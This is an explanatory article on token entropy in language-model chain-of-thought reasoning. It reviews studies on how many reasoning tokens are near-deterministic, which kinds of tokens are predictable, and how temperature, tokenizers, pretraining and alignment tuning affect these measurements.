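# Why most chain-of-thought tokens are generated with high confidence, and what that says about the efficiency of written reasoning

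## What does it mean for a model to be confident in a token?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a symbol from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A model that works through a mathematics problem in writing may produce thousands of tokens before it gives an answer, and at most of those positions it is close to certain which token comes next. Whether that makes the writing wasteful is unsettled, and the answer depends partly on the meaning of "confident", a word researchers use for several different quantities.

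### How a model writes

At every position the network takes in the whole text so far, meaning the user's question plus whatever the model has already written, and computes a score for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_V$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{V} e^{z_i/T}}$$

The result is the next-token distribution. $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. At $T = 1$, the probabilities are the ones the network learned. Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token, and raising it makes the probabilities more even.

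The program then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. Sampling from the full list can produce nonsense such as "The city of Paris is accordion Tuesday gravel," an example from University of Washington lecture slides. Many systems therefore shorten the list first. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

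The chosen token is added to the text, and the network runs again. Each run is called a forward pass, and every token requires one, which is why *Shorthand for Thought* (Zhao, Land and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of reasoning in tokens rather than characters. The pass goes through the same layers whether the token was nearly certain or one of several likely options. In the paper's tests, QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, wrote about 14,000 tokens per problem, and so needed about 14,000 forward passes, on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

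A model's chain of thought, or trace, is the text it writes before its final answer. A reasoning model is one that has learned during training to write long traces. That training often uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check gives each attempt 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and updates to the model's weights make attempts like those that scored 1 more likely.

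### Token entropy

The usual measure of how undecided a distribution is comes from Claude Shannon's information theory. For position $t$ in a trace, the token entropy is

$$H_t = -\sum_{j=1}^{V} p_{t,j} \ln p_{t,j}$$

A token with probability $p$ has surprisal $-\ln p$, which is small for likely tokens and large for unlikely ones. Entropy is the average surprisal, with each token weighted by its probability. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum of $\ln V$ when all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. For the Qwen vocabulary of 151,669 entries, that maximum is about 11.9.

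Suppose a model puts 99.9% on one token and 0.1% on another. The entropy is 0.999 × 0.0010 + 0.001 × 6.908, or about 0.008, and most of it comes from the unlikely token. With a 60/40 split, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916, or about 0.673. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses the exponential of the average entropy as a measure of the effective number of options per position, called the branching factor. By this measure, the 99.9/0.1 position has 1.008 options and the 60/40 position has 1.96.

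The two cases lie close to the cut-offs in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which found that just over half of the tokens from the model Qwen3-8B had an entropy below 0.01 and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. A token is near-deterministic if its entropy is below 0.01, which requires the most likely option to have at least 99.87% of the probability. Tokens in the most uncertain fifth are called forking tokens because the reasoning could go different ways there.

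Entropy depends on the temperature, which changes the token probabilities used to calculate it. Wang and colleagues used $T = 1$. At $T = 2$, the 99.9/0.1 split would become 96.9/3.1, the entropy would rise to 0.137, and the token would no longer count as near-deterministic.

### Nats, bits and partial distributions

Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One nat is $1/\ln 2$, about 1.44 bits, so the two worked cases come to 0.011 and 0.971 bits. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, and Papamichalis and Ruane's *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) report entropy in nats. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, and Li, Zhong and colleagues' *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) use bits.

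Other papers write "log" without stating the base. Wang and colleagues do this, as do Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Think with Confidence* and Candussio, Scalena and colleagues (2026) in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*. Sometimes the context shows which base is meant. Zhao and colleagues also omit the base from their entropy formula, but they compare entropy with the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size and report their results in bits. Yang and colleagues undo the logarithm with the exponential function, which implies nats.

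The ambiguity between nats and bits matters only for Wang and colleagues' higher figure, 0.672. If it is in nats, the least uncertain forking token resembles a 60/40 split between two tokens; if it is in bits, the split is more like 82/18. The unit makes little difference to the 0.01 cut-off, where the leading token needs 99.87% of the probability if the figure is in nats and 99.91% if it is in bits. Both figures are probably in nats, because the natural logarithm is the default in PyTorch and similar software.

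Many measurements also use just part of the distribution, because software that serves models often returns only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. Candussio and colleagues rescale those 20 probabilities to add up to 1, while Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, assign the missing probability to a single "other" token. Neither choice should matter much at a confident position. *InfoDensity* (2026) notes that the top 20 tokens hold almost all of the probability there, although an entropy estimate from 20 tokens can never exceed ln 20, about 3 nats.

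Yang and colleagues truncate the distribution more heavily, computing entropy only over the tokens that remain after nucleus sampling at 0.9. When the top token has more than 90% of the probability, it is the only one left and the entropy is exactly zero. Their averages are therefore not directly comparable with averages computed from the full distribution.

For some closed models, outsiders cannot get even 20 log-probabilities. A user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." This restriction helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from models like Qwen, whose weights anyone can download.

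### Four things called confidence

Entropy describes the distribution before the program draws a token, so it is separate from the probability of the token drawn. At the 60/40 position, the drawn token has a probability of 0.6 or 0.4, but the entropy is 0.673 either way. At the 99.9/0.1 position, the entropy is almost zero, yet one draw in a thousand produces the token with probability 0.001. A study that flags improbable tokens will therefore pick out somewhat different places than one that flags high-entropy positions.

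Fu and colleagues give "token confidence" another meaning in their method, DeepConf: the negative average log-probability of the k most probable tokens. This score rises with certainty because, as *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) explains, when one token has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities and therefore very negative logarithms. With k = 2, the 60/40 split scores 0.71 and the 99.9/0.1 split scores 3.45. At 99.9999/0.0001, the score doubles to 6.9, while the entropy only falls from 0.008 to practically zero. DeepConf's score can therefore differ widely between positions with nearly the same entropy, so an average of one over a trace is no substitute for an average of the other.

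Answer confidence is a model's confidence in its solution rather than in the next token. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) measures it by cutting a trace off at the end of a sentence, adding a phrase that forces an immediate answer, and recording the probability of the model's preferred answer. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses a trial answer of up to 16 tokens and takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.6.

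A model can be confident in its next token (low token entropy) without being confident in its final answer, or the reverse. Halfway through spelling "denominator", it assigns nearly all its probability to the next token, even though it may be far from solving the problem. Once it has a firm answer, it may still divide its probability evenly between "So" and "Thus" at the start of the next sentence.

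A model's confidence in a token is also different from the chance that the token is correct. Toney-Wails and Wails asked two models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat, to flip a coin. Each replied "Heads" in all ten trials, with an average probability of at least 0.998. Even when the prompt specified a fair coin, the entropy was at most 0.02 bits, compared with 1 bit for a real fair coin. "Heads" is a valid reply, but the models' near-certainty doesn't match the odds of a coin flip. A model can likewise put 99.9% on a wrong digit, and only a comparison with correct answers can show how often that happens. Scalena and colleagues separate confidence from correctness by comparing each forced answer with the one the model gives after its full trace, whether or not that answer is right.

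Some researchers ask the model to write down how confident it is. That figure is also generated text, so its tokens have their own probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that studies comparing these written figures with token probabilities differ on which better matches the actual rate of correct answers.

### Predictable, given what?

Token entropy depends on the entire prefix, meaning the question and every token the model has written so far. Wang and colleagues stress that it is a property of a position, not of a word. "Wait" may be one of several plausible ways to open a sentence, but it is almost certain when it comes next in the middle of a passage the model is copying.

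A model's confidence in a token depends on the text that precedes it. Suppose a problem can be solved by factoring or by the quadratic formula, and a model is equally likely to start its trace with either. That first token has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If the choice of method then determines the next fifty tokens, each of them has zero entropy, because the prefix already reveals the method. But someone who has seen only the problem cannot predict those fifty tokens, because two different passages are equally likely.

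By the chain rule for entropy, the uncertainty of a whole trace, given the question, equals the sum of the average uncertainties at each position, here 0.693 plus fifty zeros. Yang and colleagues point out that these averages run over every prefix the model might have written, whereas a measurement on a single trace covers only the prefixes that occurred in it. In either case, a low figure means that a token is predictable from the question and the tokens before it, but not necessarily from the question alone.

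The figure also leaves out what the model is undecided about. Papamichalis and Ruane give the example "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12", which involves three kinds of choice: whether to write a connective at all, which connective to write, and what to say of substance. They separate the three with an exact identity,

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H_{\text{connective}} + (1-s)\,H_{\text{content}}$$

where $s$ is the combined probability of connectives and formatting tokens, $H_b(s)$ is the entropy of the choice between that group and everything else, and the last two terms are the entropies within each group. An even split between "So" and "Thus" has an entropy of 0.693, all of it from the connective term. An even split between "12" and "7" has the same entropy, all of it from the content term, although only the second choice changes the total.

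There are two competing views of what low entropy implies for efficiency. One is that text a model generates confidently adds little, and one can remove it or never write it. Li and colleagues adopt this redundancy reading as their working hypothesis for whole steps of a trace. The other, the scaffolding reading, is that such text is easy to predict but supports the reasoning that comes after it.

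## What share of reasoning tokens is near-deterministic?

About half of reasoning tokens were near-deterministic in a measurement by Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University. They gave Qwen3-8B the 2024 and 2025 AIME questions in thinking mode, in which it writes a long trace before answering, and sampled at temperature 1. Across more than a million tokens, the entropy was below 0.01 at 50.64% of positions and above 0.672 at 20%.

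The million tokens come from one model's answers to 60 competition questions, and tokens in the same trace depend on one another. So the decimals in 50.64% mean little, and the figure could easily be different for other questions or another model.

### Where "80% of tokens are confident" comes from

Later papers also cite Wang and colleagues for a rounder number. Zhao and colleagues write that "roughly 80% of CoT tokens are generated with high confidence", and Papamichalis and Ruane write that roughly 20% of tokens carry high entropy. Both figures come from the threshold of 0.672, which Wang and colleagues set at the 80th percentile of their sample, so 80% of the tokens fall below it by construction. The same procedure would produce the same split for any model, even one with high entropy at every position or low entropy at almost all of them.

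The entropy threshold of 0.672 also doesn't cleanly separate confident choices from uncertain ones. A choice between two tokens at close to 60/40 can fall just below it and count among the 80%, though few readers would call that "high confidence". A position where the leading token has 85% of the probability and five others have 3% each also falls below it, at 0.664.

Other papers use different percentile cutoffs. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) counts a token as high-entropy if it is in the top 5% of its trace, and *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) bases one of its thresholds on the top 0.5%. *HTPO* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a training method, keeps the 80/20 split but applies it within each response. As a result, 20% of the tokens in every response count as high-entropy, even if the model generated nearly all of them with high confidence.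 A "high-entropy" token in an easy answer may therefore have lower entropy than a "low-entropy" token in a hard one. This is fine for picking a fixed fraction of tokens for training, but it can't measure how many tokens are generated with high confidence.

A fixed percentile can also hide differences between models, because the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy can be of different kinds in each. Papamichalis and Ruane examined this top 20% in a range of models on school and competition mathematics. Connectives and formatting made up 0 to 3% of it in GPT-2 and Pythia, two older model families, which they scored on reference solutions. The figure was 19 to 24% in general, coding and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, and 26 to 41% in models with extra mathematical training or training on another model's traces.

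### How lopsided the distribution is

The shape of the distribution, unlike the 80%, is something Wang and colleagues measured. Their two thresholds are enough to put a limit on how much of the total uncertainty sits in the confident half of the text. Suppose every token in that half had an entropy of 0.01, the most it could have, and every other token had the least it could have. The confident half's share of the total entropy would then be

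$$\frac{0.5064 \times 0.01}{0.5064 \times 0.01 + 0.2936 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.672} \approx 0.036$$

The half of the tokens with the lowest entropy accounts for less than 4% of the total entropy, and probably much less, since many of these tokens have entropy close to zero.

*Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a far larger sample, 45.9 million tokens collected on seven datasets. The tokens came from the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, which are Qwen models trained on the traces of a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The researchers sorted the tokens by entropy, divided them into 100 groups of equal size and plotted each group's share of the total entropy. The 60 groups with the lowest entropy together contributed almost nothing, whereas they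 would have contributed 60% if every token were equally uncertain.

This is strong evidence for the shape of the entropy distribution, because it covers three model sizes and about 45 times as many tokens as the AIME measurement. But it doesn't show that 60% of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, because a token at 0.02 would also add almost nothing to the total, which comes mostly from uncertain tokens.

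Two other papers describe the same skew. *DLER* (2025) reports it for DeepSeek-R1-7B on the 2024 AIME. *Unified Data Selection* reports it for two large collections of mathematical reasoning, OpenR1-Math-220k and Open-Math-Reasoning, where 0.5% of tokens had entropies above about 1.55 and 1.60, respectively.

An appendix to *HTPO* comes closest to repeating the original measurement. Yao and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B at temperature 1 and collected more than a million tokens, from 16 responses to each of 500 questions in the training set DAPO-Math-17K. At each end of the scale, they found kinds of words similar to those in the original study. They also found that the uncertain positions were more uncertain in wrong responses than in correct ones, which suggests that the distribution shifts with how well the model is doing. But they don't report the share of tokens below 0.01, and their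 80/20 split is a percentile cut, so the 50.64% figure still has no direct replication.

One published average is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Zhao and colleagues scored 115 million tokens of QwQ-32B's reasoning and found an average entropy of 1.27 bits (0.88 nats) per token, excluding the recurring phrases they were studying, which covered about 15% of positions. If half of the remaining tokens had an entropy near zero, the other half would have to average about 2.5 bits, equivalent to an even choice among nearly six options. A token with that entropy would rank in the top 0.5% of either of the two collections in *Unified Data Selection*, assuming that paper's figures are in nats. QwQ-32B may have a flatter distribution than the other models, or something in the scoring may have raised the entropies, but the average alone isn't enough to tell which.

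### Moving the cut-off

The best evidence on how much the threshold matters comes from *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of the tokens at which a model's chance of reaching the right answer suddenly drops. To classify these tokens, the researchers needed to know how ordinary tokens are distributed, so they measured entropy across whole traces from seven models. Each model answered 230 mathematics problems once: 100 grade-school problems from GSM1K, 100 from the harder MATH500 and all 30 from the 2025 AIME.

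They derived their thresholds from probabilities. For a given probability of the leading token, entropy is lowest when one other token has all the remaining probability. At 99%, this minimum is 0.056 nats, so any position with lower entropy must have a leading token with more than 99% of the probability. The converse doesn't hold, because a position at 99.1% can exceed 0.056 nats if many tokens share the rest. The table gives the percentage of tokens below each of four such thresholds. It counts only tokens that were the model's top choice, but other tokens are extremely rare at such low entropies.

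| Model | Sampling temperature | Below 0.325 (leader over 90%) | Below 0.199 (over 95%) | Below 0.056 (over 99%) | Below 0.008 (over 99.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 78.4 | 75.2 | 69.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7 | 81.9 | 79.2 | 73.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 75.5 | 71.9 | 64.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 77.8 | 74.5 | 66.8 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 | 82.3 | 79.6 | 73.5 | 61.3 |
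| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.6 | 84.3 | 81.6 | 74.3 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0 | 86.2 | 83.4 | 77.6 | 70.4 |

At the strictest threshold, which is slightly below the 0.01 used here, the share ranges from 52% to 70%, so "more than half" holds for all seven models, though only barely for two. At the loosest threshold, it ranges from 76% to 86%. These figures, unlike the 80th percentile in the AIME study, support the claim that about 80% of tokens in these traces are confident, if "confident" means that the leading token has more than 90% of the probability.

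The models' ranking also depends on the threshold. Llama-3.2-1B has the second-highest share of tokens below 0.325 but only the fifth-highest below 0.008, because more than a quarter of its tokens lie between the two. At 0.008, the share does not consistently rise or fall with model size, and the middle-sized model has the highest share in both the Qwen and Llama families.

Ko and colleagues also report that the token drawn was the most probable one 95% to 97% of the time. This figure overstates the share of confident tokens because it includes top choices made at less certain positions. In Qwen3-8B, 28% of all tokens were the top choice at a position with an entropy of at least 0.056. The sampling settings raise the figure further. The Qwen models used nucleus sampling at 0.8, which always draws the most probable token when its probability exceeds 80%.

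### Temperature, truncation and tokenizers

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. In one, 50.64% of its tokens fell below 0.01, while in the other 61.9% fell below 0.008, a higher share despite the stricter threshold. Ko and colleagues turned thinking mode off, used mostly easier problems and sampled at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 11-point gap.

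Temperature could explain much of the difference. Wang and colleagues include it in their entropy formula, but Ko and colleagues do not. If Ko and colleagues' figures still describe the distributions after temperature was applied, the effect near the cut-off is large. A 99/1 split has an entropy of 0.056 at temperature 1. At 0.6, the setting for the Llama models, the split becomes 99.95/0.05 and the entropy falls to 0.004, low enough for the token to count as near-deterministic.

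Temperature affects the share even if the entropies come from the unadjusted probabilities, because it changes the text. A lower temperature produces fewer unlikely tokens, so later predictions follow more ordinary prefixes. But temperature can't explain all the differences between models, since Gemma-3-4B had the highest share at every threshold and was the only model run at temperature 1.

Computing entropy over only the top 20 tokens also raises the share counted as near-deterministic. *EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026), which branches into parallel traces at uncertain positions, does this to save computation and avoid numerical noise from extremely unlikely tokens. Dropping the tail and rescaling the remaining probabilities makes the distribution more concentrated, so the result is never higher than the full entropy. The difference is usually small, but it can matter when the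 cut-off is as low as 0.01. If the leading token has 99.9% of the probability and 2,000 others share the remaining 0.1% equally, the full entropy is about 0.016 and the top-20 entropy is practically zero, so the token counts as near-deterministic only under the top-20 calculation.

Yang and colleagues' truncation, described earlier, would set the entropy of at least three-quarters of the positions to exactly zero for every model in the table.

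The share depends partly on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, even when the text and the uncertainty about it stay the same. Suppose one vocabulary splits a technical term into three tokens, and the model is sure of the second and third once it has written the first. Two of the three tokens are then near-deterministic. Another vocabulary might have a single token for the whole term, and the model may be uncertain about that token. Differences between the Qwen, Llama and Gemma rows therefore partly reflect their vocabularies, and comparisons within a family are safer.

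### Difficulty and training

Harder questions are associated with more uncertainty, at least among the most uncertain tokens. In the *EAGER* tests, Scalena and colleagues sampled 32 traces per question from Qwen3-4B on five sets of mathematics, science and coding problems. They averaged the entropies in the top 0.1% of each trace and compared that average with the proportion of the 32 answers that were correct. The correlation was about −0.55, so questions with higher peaks tended to have fewer correct answers. Because this measure covers only the top 0.1%, it doesn't show whether the near-deterministic share also falls on hard questions. Guan and colleagues, considering the whole distribution, argue that a fixed entropy threshold does not carry over between models or levels of difficulty. Their method for stopping a trace early instead compares the average entropy of the latest stretch of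 text with the average for the trace so far.

Training can also shift the distribution, in either direction. *DLER* compares DeepSeek-R1-7B with two versions trained further with reinforcement learning to produce shorter traces. Laser-DE-L4096-7B had markedly fewer high-entropy tokens than the original, while DLER-R1-7B had slightly more. Wang and colleagues found that RLVR mainly changed the tokens that were already uncertain, while the entropy of the confident ones stayed within a narrow range. If that is typical, the near-deterministic share should be fairly stable under this kind of training, although their result comes from a single model, Qwen3-14B.

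### Outside mathematics, and on newer models

The most useful figure from another field is for Verilog, a language engineers use to describe digital circuits. In *EARL*, Shi and Gao (2025) measured the entropy of more than 210,000 Verilog tokens from a 7B DeepSeek coding model at temperature 1, and found that over 80% were below 0.15. They measured the share below a fixed threshold, whereas the AIME study set the share at 80% and found the threshold that covered it, which was 0.672 for Qwen3-8B. The comparison indicates that entropy was more concentrated near zero in the Verilog sample. Some of the difference may come from the model, which Shi and Gao had first fine-tuned on examples of the same kind of code. The tokens are also finished code, which has rigid syntax, rather than reasoning about what code to write.

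Average entropy in other kinds of text also depends on the task. *WaterMod* (2025), a paper on watermarking generated text, found lower average entropy on grade-school mathematics and Python problems than on continuations of ordinary web text. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write the same GPU routines in several forms. For every routine, average entropy was higher in TVM IR, a compiler's internal format, than in CUDA, Nvidia's GPU language, though the experiment didn't identify the cause. These averages don't give the share of near-deterministic tokens, because a few very uncertain tokens can raise an average as much as many slightly uncertain ones.

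No one appears to have published the share of tokens below any fixed entropy threshold for reasoning traces about law, medicine or everyday planning, or for models released in 2026. The 2026 studies above that report shares or cumulative distributions used models from 2025 or earlier, with at most 32 billion parameters. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for evaluating tool-using agents, measures token entropy, so researchers have begun to collect this kind of data in newer settings.

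## Why are most tokens so predictable, and which ones are they?

In this invented example, a model solving x² − 5x + 6 = 0 has found the roots 2 and 3 and continues, "Wait, hold on. Substituting x = 3 into x² − 5x + 6 gives 9 − 15 + 6 = 0." This line is about 30 tokens long with a typical tokenizer. The table shows where a model would probably be uncertain, based on expectations rather than measurements.

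| Text | Likely entropy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, hold | High at both words | The model could have given its answer, or followed "Wait" with "maybe" or "no" |
| on. | Low | Rest of a stock phrase |
| Sub | High | "Plugging in" or "If" would also fit |
| stituting | Low | Word ending |
| x = | Low | The equation has only one unknown |
| 3 | High | The model could test 2 first |
| into | Low | "Substituting" calls for it |
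| x² − 5x + 6 | Low | Copied from the question |
| gives | Moderate | "equals" and "yields" mean the same |
| 9 − 15 + 6 = 0 | Low | Results of small calculations |

Only about five of the 30 tokens involve a real choice. Most of the others are predictable for one of four reasons.

Some tokens are word endings because the tokenizer has single entries for common words but builds rarer ones from pieces. Once the model has written "Sub" and "stit", very few English words still fit. Stock phrases are predictable for the same reason. After "Wait" and "hold", the next word is almost certainly "on".

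Copied text is predictable because the network has access to the whole prefix at every position. Once the model starts repeating the polynomial from the question, it can look up each next symbol there. The prefix determines the result of a calculation but doesn't contain it, so the model's certainty depends on its skill at arithmetic. It will be sure of 5 × 3 but may well be unsure of the middle digits of 347 × 862.

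The evidence for these kinds comes mostly from lists of words. Wang and colleagues calculated the average entropy of every token that occurred more than 100 times in their AIME sample. The 100 tokens with the lowest averages were mostly word suffixes, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes low-entropy tokens as "syntax, routine algebra, common suffixes".

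Such lists can't show copying, because any word can appear in a copied passage and the ranking averages over every place a word occurs. Neither paper counts the near-deterministic tokens of each kind, so it isn't known whether word endings or copied formulas make up more of the confident half.

### Is "wait" uncertain or predictable?

Connectives such as "wait", "however" and "thus" are at the top of Wang and colleagues' ranking, along with words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "assume", while parts of formulas are at the bottom. Zhao and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They divide reasoning into structural tokens, which are recurring phrases such as "Wait, hold on" and "let us verify", and organic tokens, which are specific to the problem and include mathematical expressions and intermediate results. They describe the structural tokens as low-entropy and the organic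 ones as higher-entropy.

Much of this conflict disappears when we separate the start of a phrase from its continuation. The model is uncertain whether to write "Wait", but after "hold" it is confident that "on" comes next. Zhao and colleagues' argument is about continuations, which they expect to be almost certain. Wang and colleagues rank single tokens, and "wait" usually comes at the start of a phrase.

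Papamichalis and Ruane resolve the conflict in a similar way, using their division of entropy between connectives and substance. In an example they construct, the model at the boundary between two thoughts is equally likely to write a connective or not, and several connectives are plausible, but the substance is nearly settled, with an entropy of 0.08 nats. In the middle of a calculation, a connective is unlikely and the substance is much less certain, at 1.34 nats. Ordinary token entropy is higher at the boundary, although the uncertainty about substance there is about 16 times smaller.

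Zhao and colleagues' own measurements don't fit this explanation neatly. They found recurring phrases with an algorithm that repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring tokens, and kept the 250 most frequent as candidate supertokens, single vocabulary entries that would each replace a phrase. In QwQ-32B's traces, tokens that open a phrase had an average entropy of 1.11 bits, compared with 1.03 for tokens that continue one and 1.27 for all other tokens.

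Openings average less entropy than ordinary content, so they are not the uncertain part. Continuations average 1.03 bits, about the uncertainty of an even choice between two options, so they are far from deterministic.

The make-up of the list probably explains both results. Only 16 of the 250 phrases are in the backtracking group, which includes those that start with "Wait". Another 124 are in a group where most phrases are a comma followed by a word, such as ", so" and ", which". In ", so", the comma counts as the opening and "so" as the continuation, even though "so" is the sort of connective that marks a fork. The word after "Let's" can also be a real choice, even within a stock phrase, since the list includes "Let's" followed by "check", "assume", "consider" and "reconsider".

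Longer phrases fit the expected pattern better. In phrases of length 16 or more, the continuations had 79% less entropy than ordinary content, or about 0.27 bits. (The lengths appear to be in characters, since "Let's reconsider" has 16 characters but three tokens.) The reduction was 33% at length 2. There was no reduction at length 3, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a high share of transition words.

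The order of the three groups is more reliable than their averages, which are hard to reconcile with other measurements, as the previous section explained. Zhao and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, score a sample of the same traces. All the averages rose but the order stayed the same, with ordinary content at 1.98 bits, openings at 1.47 and continuations at 1.36.

### Formulas, digits and rewording

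Separating openings from continuations doesn't explain every case, partly because a piece of a formula isn't always predictable. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) gives an example in which a model mistakenly wrote the "e" in "x-2=e", and the entropy at that position was high. Some published lists of high-entropy tokens can't show how common such cases are. Guan and colleagues, for example, found that high-entropy tokens were mainly transition words, but they had kept only complete English words, which excluded most pieces of formulas.

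Digits don't fit the structural/organic division well. They should be organic because they are parts of expressions and results, yet 36 of the 250 recurring phrases contain just a single digit or a one-letter variable. Candussio and colleagues found that numeric tokens have markedly lower entropy than other tokens in mathematical traces, and suggest this is because a single-digit token has so few alternatives.

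That can only be part of the reason. If all ten digits were equally likely, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats, more than three times the threshold for a forking token. Since digits have low entropy, one digit must usually be much more likely than the others, presumably because the model is copying a number or finishing an easy calculation. Digits are still important despite their low entropy, since they are among the most valuable tokens to keep when researchers delete parts of a mathematical trace.

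The two accounts also differ on where most of the uncertainty is, and each is partly right. Papamichalis and Ruane measured this for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as it solved problems from MATH-500. The choice of whether to write a connective or formatting token made up 19% of the total entropy, and the choice of which one made up another 19%. The remaining 61% came from all other tokens. Connectives therefore account for more of the uncertainty than their number would suggest, but most of it comes from other tokens. These are all the tokens that are neither formatting nor on a list of 71 connectives, so they include "of" and "the" as well as numbers.

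An uncertain token doesn't always mark a decision, either. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies planning tokens by their function in the solution. Most of them were in the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Many of the others only varied the wording, like "gives" in the algebra line.

But connectives, though labeled "structural", also carry information about the content that follows. In another test of the same distilled model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that knowing which connective the model had generated reduced uncertainty about the next content token by 0.81 nats on average, more than the 0.69 nats in a fair coin flip.

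### What pretraining contributes

Wang and colleagues attribute the low entropy of most tokens to pretraining, when a model learns to predict large amounts of existing text. Most of that text follows the conventions of grammar, spelling and notation, and a model has to follow them too if it is to write fluently. Wang and colleagues contrast this with older uses of reinforcement learning, where a program typically draws each action from a bell curve of fixed width, so it is equally uncertain at every step.

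Papamichalis and Ruane's measurements support this explanation, though their paper doesn't test it. They used teacher forcing, giving several models the same reference solutions to grade-school math problems and recording the entropy at each position. The average was 2.89 nats for GPT-2, from 2019, 1.86 for Pythia-1.4B, and 0.49 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

All three models were only pretrained, and the last two are almost the same size, so neither later training nor size can explain the gap between those two. The most likely cause is that Qwen2.5's pretraining was much longer and included far more mathematics. The models use different tokenizers, which makes the comparison rough, but that probably can't explain a nearly fourfold difference.

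### Text becomes more predictable as it grows

Pretraining explains why predictions are good in general. Yang and colleagues studied two further influences, the growing prefix and the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. For a whole output, the branching factor is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)}{N}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $Y_{1:N}$ is an output of $N$ tokens and $H$ is the entropy of the whole output. A tree that splits $B$ ways at each of $N$ steps has $B^N$ end points. The formula gives the $B$ for which this number equals the exponential of the total entropy, which one can read as the effective number of different outputs.

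The branching factor is an average, so trees of different shapes can have the same value. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two-token outputs have a branching factor of 2 whether there are two equally likely options at each step or four at the first step and one at the second. Reasoning text is more like the second case, with a few wide forks and long stretches that hardly branch.

The researchers sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models and computed the branching factor for every five tokens. It usually fell smoothly as the output grew. The tasks ranged from multiple-choice questions to news and stories, and it fell even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. Because a random string offers no topic, that result is harder to explain by the model gradually settling on a topic or a plan.

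To test whether the prefix causes the branching factor to fall, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped where the random tokens ended, then generally declined again as the model wrote more. This happened in both pretrained models and the assistants made from them. The result was unclear only for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose branching factor stays between about 1.1 and 1.4, a range where sampling noise can hide the shape of the curve.

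The test shows that the fall depends on what the prefix contains, so position in the output isn't enough to produce it. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall more specifically to the model conditioning on its own text. Random tokens are a weak comparison for that claim because they differ from the model's text in coherence as well as authorship. Replacing the prefix with coherent text by another writer would test whether authorship matters.

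New information can also interrupt the decline. In a second experiment, the model played an agent with a plan, such as a warehouse robot carrying a fragile package, and received a message about its surroundings. The branching factor was higher after a message that a cart was blocking the corridor than after one that all was going well. A trace without tools or user messages contains no surprises from outside, although the model can still reach an unexpected result on its own.

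It isn't clear how far the decline continues in long traces. Yang and colleagues capped stories at 1,024 tokens and outputs in a word-avoidance task at 512, while a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens on a hard problem.

### What alignment tuning adds

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example conversations and on human preferences between answers. Yang and colleagues call this alignment tuning, and they found that it cut the branching factor two- to fivefold overall. In the extreme case, at the start of outputs, the branching factor fell from about 12 to 1.2. The overall reduction lowers entropy by 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token, and the extreme case lowers it from 2.5 nats to 0.2.

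The training stage that most reduced the branching factor differed between models. Yang and colleagues compared released intermediate versions of OLMo-2 models on story writing. In the 7B model, training on example answers reduced the branching factor by 42%, and training on preferences reduced it by 21%. In the 13B model, the figures were 15% and 26%.

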